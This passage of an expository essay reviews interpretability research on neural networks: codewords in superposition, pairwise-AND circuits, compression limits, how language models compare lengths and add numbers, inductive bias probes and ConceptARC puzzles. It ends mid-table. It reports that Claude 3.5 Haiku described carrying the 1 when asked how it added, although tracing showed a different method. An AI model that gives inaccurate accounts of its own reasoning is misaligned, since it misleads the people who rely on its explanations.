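If a single input has the value 0.5, the neurons in its codeword receive about 0.17 each. The other neurons receive about −0.01, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output weights convert this pattern into a large value for the right function and small values for the others. If the input is −0.5, the signs reverse and its codeword stays inactive, as it should. The output weights are nearly proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Replacing the trained output weights with a scaled pseudoinverse increased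 the loss by only 15%.

To test whether the codeword identifies the function, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values from one input and put them on the neurons of another input's codeword. They did this for every pair of codewords of the same length, and the largest output always belonged to the second codeword.

The researchers also replaced all the weights with values determined by the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all the others, and a scale for the output. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gives a loss about 28 times as high. Codewords that the researchers designed, with five neurons each and little overlap, worked just as well (1.12 times). It therefore matters little which neurons represent which function, provided the codewords do not overlap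 much.

The main error is that an active input's output is consistently too small. When one input is active, its output rises at only about 0.81 times the correct rate, so an input of 0.5 gives about 0.41. This happens because of interference between functions that share neurons. An active input also affects the outputs of the other functions, which should be zero. Reducing all the outputs makes these unwanted effects smaller, but it also reduces the active input's output.

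There is a good case that this network represents all 100 functions. Each has an identifiable vehicle, its codeword, and the swap test shows that the rest of the network uses it. By the same standard, the network trained on squared error represents 50 functions exactly and the other 50 not at all. The spread of errors across functions distinguishes these cases, which the average error cannot do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this spread by dividing the standard deviation of the errors by their mean. This ratio would be 1 if half of the functions had equal errors and the rest had none. It was 0.999 for squared error and 0.031 for the fourth power.

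It makes little practical difference whether we say the network represents ReLU(x) or, more strictly, 0.81 × ReLU(x). More training on the same inputs would not remove the undershoot, because it is part of what makes the loss low. But the undershoot is almost identical for all 100 functions, so a later layer could correct it by multiplying every output by 1.23, although this would also magnify the interference. No such correction would help the prime network with 49, because its neurons do not contain the information that 49 is divisible by 7.

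Some details remain unexplained. The large weights vary by about 17%, roughly two thirds of which arises because neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights. A network with 500 neurons and 1,000 functions also had evenly spread errors, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same mechanism. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports similar codes in a network trained on a different task, so they are less likely to be peculiar to this one.

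### An AND for every pair

Computing ReLUs with ReLU neurons is a rather special task. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that requires combining inputs. The network receives a list of yes-or-no inputs and must determine, for every pair, whether both are on. The simplest solution has one neuron for each pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so a network with 100 inputs needs 4,950 neurons.

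Their construction needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a small random selection of the inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are on. To check whether two inputs are both on, the readout averages the neurons that read both. If both inputs are on, all of these neurons are active. If only one is on, a neuron becomes active only if it also reads another active input, which is rare when few inputs are on. For a fixed level of error and number of active inputs, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

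In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on this task, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and exactly three inputs on at a time. Only three of the 4,950 pairs then have both inputs on, so a network that always output "no" would be right 99.94% of the time. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that pairs with neither input on, pairs with one on and pairs with both on contributed equally.

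In the trained networks, every neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, unlike in Hänni and colleagues' construction. These weights were typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows each class's activation when no other input is on and each neuron adds a constant of 0.05.

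| Inputs on | A: both weights positive | B₁: only the first positive | B₂: only the second positive | C: both weights negative | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the ReLUs, the weights would cancel and the last column would be zero in every row. The AND comes entirely from the ReLUs turning negative sums into zero. A different grouping of the same neurons gives the AND of any other pair. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout reduces it by averaging over many neurons in each class. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, this makes the dense circuit more accurate than the sparse construction when few inputs are active.

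A readout of the whole layer can approximately recover all 4,950 ANDs, although no neuron here represents a particular pair. The trained networks spread every AND over all their neurons even when they have 4,950, enough for one per pair, so a shortage of neurons is not the only reason for this arrangement.

With ten or more inputs on, the networks often learned something simpler, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. Their output for a pair was only a count of its inputs that were on, multiplied by roughly 0.4, so 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Applying a threshold of 0.6 to this output would give the right answer in every case.

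Hänni and colleagues define two standards for representing a feature. A feature is linearly separable if some linear readout is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. The count meets this standard for AND. The stricter standard, ε-linear representation, requires the readout to be within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. The count differs from the correct value by 0.4 when one input is on.

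Suppose a later layer adds the outputs for two pairs of inputs to find how many pairs are fully on. The sum is 0.8 if both inputs of the first pair are on and both of the second are off. It is also 0.8 if one input of each pair is on, although the correct answers are one and zero, respectively. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some cases where features are merely separable, even another layer of neurons cannot make the AND or the OR of two features separable. So the network that counts is better described as representing how many of the two inputs are on than whether both are.

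Meeting even the stricter standard does not show that a network uses the functions it represents. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights almost certainly has an accurate linear readout for every AND. Before training, nothing in the network uses these readouts. In Baker and colleagues' terms, a random layer makes the ANDs usable, but only the trained output weights in a network like Newgas's use them.

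### How far compression can go

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how many functions a layer can compute in this way. They count the tasks that one network design must be able to perform with different weights. For example, there are 100! ways to rearrange 100 inputs, and specifying one takes about 525 bits. The weights must contain this information. If the weights formed a single square matrix and each held one bit, the layer would need at least 23 neurons, since 22 × 22 is only 484.

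In general, computing m functions requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, both for rearrangements and for choices of pairwise ANDs. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes such ANDs without errors using on the order of √m log m neurons, so this lower bound is nearly tight. The bound holds only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't determine whether 50 neurons are enough for a particular set of 100 functions.

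Hänni and colleagues' much smaller number is consistent with this because their network with the fewest neurons performs one fixed task and has a separate position for each input and output. Adler and Shavit require the inputs and outputs to be in superposition too, and the same design to work for any choice of pairs.

A layer of n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Finding many features in a layer therefore does not show that the layer computed them, since some may have come from earlier layers or directly from the input.

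Adler and Shavit prove that a version of the limit holds even for networks that are allowed to give wrong answers on some inputs. If a design has too few neurons, it will make more errors than that version allows on some tasks in the class, whatever its weights.

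## Heuristics for arithmetic and measurement in language models

When a network's errors follow a heuristic, the three views differ on whether the network misrepresents the target or does not represent it at all. Errors in language models are harder to interpret than the prime network's error on 49, because a model may contain all the information it needs to answer correctly and still answer incorrectly. Comparing lengths and adding numbers are good test cases because we know the exact rule for each.

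### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki and colleagues put questions like this to seven language models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. To measure how close each comparison is, they defined a quantity margin. If the two numerals are r₁ and r₂, and the sizes of their units are s₁ and s₂, then:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

The logarithms are to base 10, and a positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with unit sizes in metres, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The numerals contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so they almost cancel. All the models did well when the margin was far from zero and worse as it approached zero.

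A model could compare two lengths by converting them to the same unit, or by using two rough cues, which are the larger numeral and the larger unit. To distinguish these possibilities, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple formulas, called surrogates, to predict how strongly a model favours one answer over the other. The table shows how much of the variance in this preference each surrogate explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In close comparisons, the margin is between −0.2 and 0.2, so the longer length is at most 1.6 times the shorter.

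| What the surrogate uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each length on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact differences between the numerals and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The margin's low score on close comparisons is weak evidence that the model doesn't compare exactly. A model that compared perfectly would switch abruptly from one answer to the other at a margin of zero, and the surrogate's straight line would fit that jump badly.

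The high score of the two rough cues is better evidence. The metric units differ by a factor of at least 10, so in a close comparison between different units, the larger unit always comes with the smaller numeral. The cues then show only which side has the larger unit, which is almost no help in deciding which length is greater. Since they still predict most of the model's preference, the model must consistently lean towards one kind of answer. If it leans towards the larger unit, for example, it gets 110 cm and 1.2 m right but 130 cm and 1.2 m wrong. (When the units are the same, the larger numeral gives the right answer, so correct comparisons account for part of the fit.)

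Sasaki and colleagues also tested the cues with interchange interventions. They looked for one set of directions in the model's activations for the difference between the numerals and another for the difference between the units, then replaced the value along each set with the value from a different question. For example, the numerals in "500 km or 5 m" contribute +2 to the margin, and the units in "3 mm or 8 m" contribute −3. The sum is −1, so a model given both values should choose the second quantity. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the interventions produced the predicted answer between 87.6% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. The alternative hypothesis, that the model first puts each length on a common scale, predicted the answers less accurately in every layer they reported.

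These interventions support part of the heuristic account by suggesting that the model keeps the numerals and units separate and that both affect its answer. But Sasaki and colleagues calculated the predicted answers by adding the two exact differences, which gives the margin. A model that followed the exact rule by finding the two differences and then adding them would therefore also pass the test. The evidence that the model combines the differences crudely comes from the surrogates. Sasaki and colleagues also say that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

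They could also predict the margin from the model's activations at the end of the second quantity, though a prediction that is good overall may still be too rough for close comparisons. The model therefore has more of what it needs than the prime network does. It has both numerals, both units and at least a rough estimate of which length is greater, but it seems to lack a precise way of combining them. For close comparisons, the model is better described as not making the exact comparison than as making it incorrectly.

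This applies to answers the model gives immediately. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at a few answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a related model that writes out its reasoning first. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also noted that one length was far larger than the other. A model may use a quick cue in one setting and the exact rule in another, like the adult who reconsiders 91 after working out its factors.

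### Many rules for one answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They swapped activations between problems to find the parts of each model that affect its answers. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where later layers compute the answer. When the researchers kept only the parts that affect the answers and set everything else to its average value, the model retained 96% of its performance.

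In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for most of this performance. Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems that activated each neuron most strongly with those that fit a simple pattern, such as "the first number is even". If the overlap was above 60%, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. By this measure, 91% of these neurons implemented at least one heuristic.

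Together, rules like these can determine an answer exactly even if each leaves many possibilities open. If the answer to 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180 and ends in 8, it must be 158, 168 or 178. A second range, such as 140 to 165, would leave only 158.

Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. The loss was only partial because several heuristics support each answer and some neurons do not respond to every problem that fits their pattern.

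Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, also combines rough and precise information. When it adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, but a trace of its computation shows the two paths instead.

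The part of Claude that adds the last digits 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table, and the model uses it for more than sums written with a plus sign. It also helps the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, counting from 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing this part with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The part's use in such different contexts is some evidence that the model represents the addition of last digits in general. But this evidence comes from tracing individual problems, so it does not show what share of the model's additions work this way.

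### Clocks and pizzas

By contrast, small networks trained on modular addition can learn an exact general method. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2.

These networks often begin by memorising the training examples and do badly on new ones. They learn to answer new ones only after much more training, often quite suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In 2023, Neel Nanda and four co-authors examined transformers that had grokked. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the transformers had arranged the numbers on circles, typically using between three and eight different step sizes, and added two numbers by adding their angles. This method became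 known as the clock algorithm.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can solve the same task differently. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the "clock" algorithm, which arranges the numbers on a circle and adds the angles of the two inputs. A version with constant attention, which cannot easily multiply its inputs, learned the "pizza" algorithm, which also arranges the numbers on a circle but takes the point halfway between the two inputs.

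On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the point halfway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and so does the point halfway between 2 and 6. Both pairs add up to 8. The pair 9 and 11 also adds up to 8 on the clock, but its halfway point lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. So all pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one line through the centre, and the network can find the sum by working out which line a point is closest to. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name.

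The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, 8 and 10, but both halfway points lie exactly at the centre. The formulas for the two algorithms show the same weakness. Each gives a score to every candidate answer c, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

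Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza score shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough to opposite to cause errors.

The network compensates by using several circles with different step sizes, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network.

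A single pizza circle is therefore a heuristic with predictable errors. Combining several circles removes most of those errors, much as later layers of Othello-GPT corrected the rule for A4.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that includes the right one, and the overlap between several groups identifies it. These groups don't have to match exact remainders, so the method also works when the limit is a prime number such as 59. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of different step sizes grows roughly with the logarithm of the limit.

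The exact general method in these small networks narrows down the answer much as the rules for 226 − 68 do, using many parts that each rule out some possibilities.

### Circles in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

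Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number both by its position on a line, which gives its approximate size, and by its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit. Neighbouring digits on this circle are 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. For 6 + 9, adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees, the position for 5, the last digit of 15. They call this representation a helix because a line combined with a circle forms a spiral.

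To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced its activations for the first number with the best-fitting helix. On a prompt with the wrong first number, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 at the best layer, or 86% of the 8.34 increase from the real activations. Removing the helix damaged performance about as much as removing all of that layer's activations for the number.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for 80% accuracy. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helices preserved roughly 75% of their performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out exactly how the network combines two helices into one.

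The circles may make addition more reliable. The models' representation of size is almost perfectly linear, with a line explaining 99.7% of the variance in the part of the activations examined. Yet adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. Small errors that hardly affect the fit can be larger than the distance between neighbouring numbers. A representation can therefore match its target closely by one measure and still be too imprecise for the task.

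### Whether the accounts conflict

| | Bag of heuristics | Two paths | Helix and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-J in most detail, also Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B |
| Problems | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Individual additions | Additions of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Main method | Classify neurons and switch them off | Trace which parts affect the answer and replace some of them | Fit formulas to activations and substitute the fitted values |
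| How much it explains | The selected parts retain 96% of performance, and 91% of the top neurons match a heuristic | No overall figure | The helix has 86% of the effect of the real activations, and the neuron formulas preserve about 75% of performance |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which account is the most complete. They also don't show that an account is correct. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the outputs of single circles from the pizza network, even though that network doesn't use the clock algorithm. The pizza formula explained about 99%.

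The accounts partly describe the same mechanism in different terms. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers responds to sums that end in a particular digit. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the helix's circle with a period of 10. Claude's path for last digits has a similar function, and its path for approximating the sum resembles both the heuristics for ranges and the linear part of the helix.

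The disagreement is about how the parts work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and deny that it is a robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered process in which earlier layers build a representation of the sum that later layers use. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement.

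There is good evidence that GPT-J has a shared representation of the sum. A helix for the sum models the activations at the final position with only nine parameters, but at some layers it had more effect on the answer than a standard 27-dimensional summary. The helix was less important in Llama3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably uses modified algorithms, partly because Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama3-8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J. The bag of heuristics may therefore describe Llama better than it describes GPT-J.

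*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that use periodic features to compute sums. The model also uses ordinary base-10 addition for questions about cycles, rather than a separate clock-like mechanism for each cycle. But interventions on the periodic features changed the model's answers only when scaled up by a factor of 10, which suggests that later computation does not depend on these features alone.

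### What goes wrong in a sum

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. For 36 + 59, these errors would be 85 and 105. The last digit is right in both cases, so the model has computed part of the sum correctly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark think such errors arise when GPT-J turns the helix into an answer, because the scores it gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. The numbers 10 above and below the right answer therefore receive high scores too. A failure to carry would make answers that are 10 too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but the researchers found no significant difference.

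Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of errors in Llama3-8B by comparing 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. The problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics was not the cause. But on those problems, the neurons contributed slightly less to the score of the right answer.

Carrying may matter more in long sums, such as those with ten digits. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account by Wen and colleagues in which noise sometimes pushes the model's internal carry signal across the boundary between one digit and the next, which tends to produce an off-by-one error.

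If noise changes a model's signal for the carry and the model uses that signal, it misrepresents the carry. If GPT-J forms the right helix for 95 and then outputs 85, its internal state represents the sum correctly and the error occurs later. The prime network differs from both cases because it has no test for 7. No one has found a rule that predicts GPT-J's wrong answers as exactly as the three divisors predict the prime network's. So the argument that the model does not represent the target concept is much weaker for these sums than for close comparisons of length.

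The carry example still depends on showing that the model uses information about carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that Yan and colleagues detected this information with probes but did not show that the model uses it.

### When networks learn to carry

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learns to represent the carry explicitly at each step if the problems are suitably formatted. According to the paper, this is compatible with the heuristics found in large pretrained models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

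The way a model divides numbers into tokens, the pieces of text it processes, also affects how it does arithmetic. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as one token, so it cannot simply add digit by digit from right to left. Nikankin and colleagues say that their conclusions might not hold for models that receive one digit at a time. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested the effect of tokenization by training models on addition from scratch. When a sum covered several tokens, the model had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, which wraps back to 0 after 999, and it developed circular representations. When the whole sum fitted into one token, several strategies were possible, and the representations depended on the training procedure.

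We therefore cannot assume that a current frontier model adds in the same way as GPT-J or even Llama. Most of the models in these studies are much smaller, and many reasoning models now write out intermediate steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier work had established that a large reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm. The steps a model writes may also not show the method it used, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had used a different method.

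## Whether failure on new inputs shows that the concept is missing

The three views also disagree about networks that succeed on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. A child who can compare faces but not arrows seems to lack a general concept of sameness. By the same reasoning, a network that identifies primes correctly up to 120 but then labels 121 as prime lacks a general concept of a prime. People who have a concept can usually apply it to new cases and use it in new tasks. If a network can't do this, the simplest explanation is that it learned something narrower.

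But a network could also fail on new inputs even though it has the concept. Suppose a network tests whether a number is divisible by each of the eleven primes up to 31, and it is given numbers spelled out in words. If the part that reads the input can't turn "ninety-one" into 91, the answers will be wrong even though the tests work. Another network might run all eleven tests but also contain a leftover shortcut that overrides them on unfamiliar inputs. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular test), and a person can have either without the other.

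### Testing what a network learns next

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and four co-authors trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The models nearly always produced legal turns, but the street map that best fitted their routes contained streets that do not exist, and the models performed badly when detours were introduced. The study, which also tested the championship version of Othello-GPT, examined finished models on the task they had learned.

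In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead train a finished model a little further on a new task and look at how it generalises. They call this method an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it does not read the model's activations.

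Their simplest case is a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network sees only the moves, which are left, right and stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on 100 labelled sequences, and repeat this for 100 such datasets. A network that works with positions should give both of these sequences the same label every time. If m(x) is the network's prediction for a sequence x, and φ(x) is the position where x ends, the two scores are:

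respecting states = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing states = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

The test needs to measure both whether a network treats inputs in the same state alike and whether it distinguishes inputs in different states, because a network that always outputs 0 does the first perfectly without doing the second at all. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The scores do not measure accuracy, since a small dataset leaves several correct ways to label the remaining positions.

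Before this extra training, all five kinds of network tested predicted only legal moves on the line. Yet the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. The best network, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher on shorter lines.

### Orbits without forces

The researchers also trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of the positions of the star and its planets. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned only to predict orbits, as Kepler did, or had also learned the mechanics that Newton used to explain them.

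In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers trained the transformer further on simple functions of this state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

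F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known states recovered the right law all five times.

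A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. The researchers therefore revealed the force at two moments in each test orbit, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the results were no better.

This is good evidence that the transformer did not have Newton's concepts in a form it could easily reuse, but not that it misrepresented orbits. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws could also predict orbits well without any notion of force. The five formulas also don't show which rules the transformer uses, because a program that has to return a formula will find one even for predictions that are mostly noise. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

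Three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a smaller version of the test. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, but the prompt did not label these numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law on request, so they seem to have the concept but not to have used it here. A physics student who received an unlabelled column of numbers might make the same mistake.

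### The same test on Othello

For Othello, the state is the whole board. The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict moves with one that started the new tasks from random weights. The first two rows show scores from the inductive bias probe, and the others show accuracy on new tasks that depend only on the board.

| Test | Random weights | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
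| Respecting boards | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishing boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Comparing Black's discs on the edge squares | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Judging by the first two rows, learning Othello did not help the transformer use the board and made it worse at telling boards apart, whereas the next two rows suggest that it helped a great deal. Vafa and colleagues emphasise the probe and report that its scores correlate with success on the new tasks. But they don't say whether these correlations are positive or negative, and among the networks trained on moves, the one best at distinguishing boards was the worst at all three tasks.

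A network that represents each square separately, as Othello-GPT seems to, can easily count discs. But to learn random labels, it has to treat each board as a unit and ignore everything else it represents about the game, such as the order of the moves. The probe's scores also depend on how much extra training the network gets. With 500 examples instead of 10, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The probe covered only the first ten moves of the game. It therefore shows that the transformer doesn't use the board as its default basis for learning, but not that it has no representation of the board.

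The networks seem to use the set of legal next moves instead. On the line of five positions, for example, the three middle positions all allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues scored how well networks distinguish states, separating pairs that allow the same moves from pairs that do not. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second, and all five kinds of network showed this gap in both games. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The transformer does not treat boards with the same legal moves as identical, however, since 0.46 is well above zero.

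### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the same three language models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is related to ARC-AGI-1, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, but is easier. In the text version, a number from 0 to 9 stands for each colour.

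The models had to state their rule as well as draw the grid. The researchers called a rule "intended" if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fitted the examples without capturing the concept, and "incorrect" if it did not fit the examples. One person classified each rule and another reviewed it. In a separate check with four people, pairs agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules.

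In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead produced a rule that sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples, even though the colour numbers were arbitrary. It gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

The table shows the results for the text version. The models could also run Python code. The people saw pictures, and their results leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

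| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but for about 27% of its correct grids it gave a rule that missed the intended concept. People might have used more shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

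In one puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude used an unintended rule, choosing the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This tends to work because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. According to Beger and colleagues, it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. But the rule would fail if a thin diagonal line lay on top, because such a line has a low density even when nothing covers it.

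These results depend on the models' own descriptions. The stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, but the model may not have used that rule to produce the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 also matched its answer. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

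With pictures instead of text, the pattern reversed. o3 drew only 29.2% of grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Many failures came from misreading the picture, such as its grid size, and Beger and colleagues found visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. When a model states the intended rule but misreads the picture and draws the wrong grid, it has fairly clearly found the right concept and failed for another reason.

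Beger and colleagues did not test newer models on ConceptARC, but in a preliminary experiment they gave GPT-5.2 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 with the numbers replaced by symbols such as "?" and "&". Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another, so some of its success depended on the usual numbers. They note that reasoning models now score higher than people on ARC-AGI-1. But those scores count correct grids, so they don't show how often the models found the intended rule.

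### Predicting failures from the inside

If a network's internal states represent a concept, knowing about them should help us predict when the network will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including judging whether a price lies between two others. They started from a causal model of each task and used interchange interventions to locate its variables in the network.

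Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks the network's answer to a new question. They copy the network's state for a key variable from the new question into its processing of several familiar questions that it answers correctly. If the copied state affects those answers as the causal model predicts, the network probably computed the variable properly for the new question, and its answer is probably right. If it doesn't, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

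They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the ten changes they made to the inputs, and compares the method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to detect right answers from the last token of the prompt. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, it shows the best version of each.

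| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
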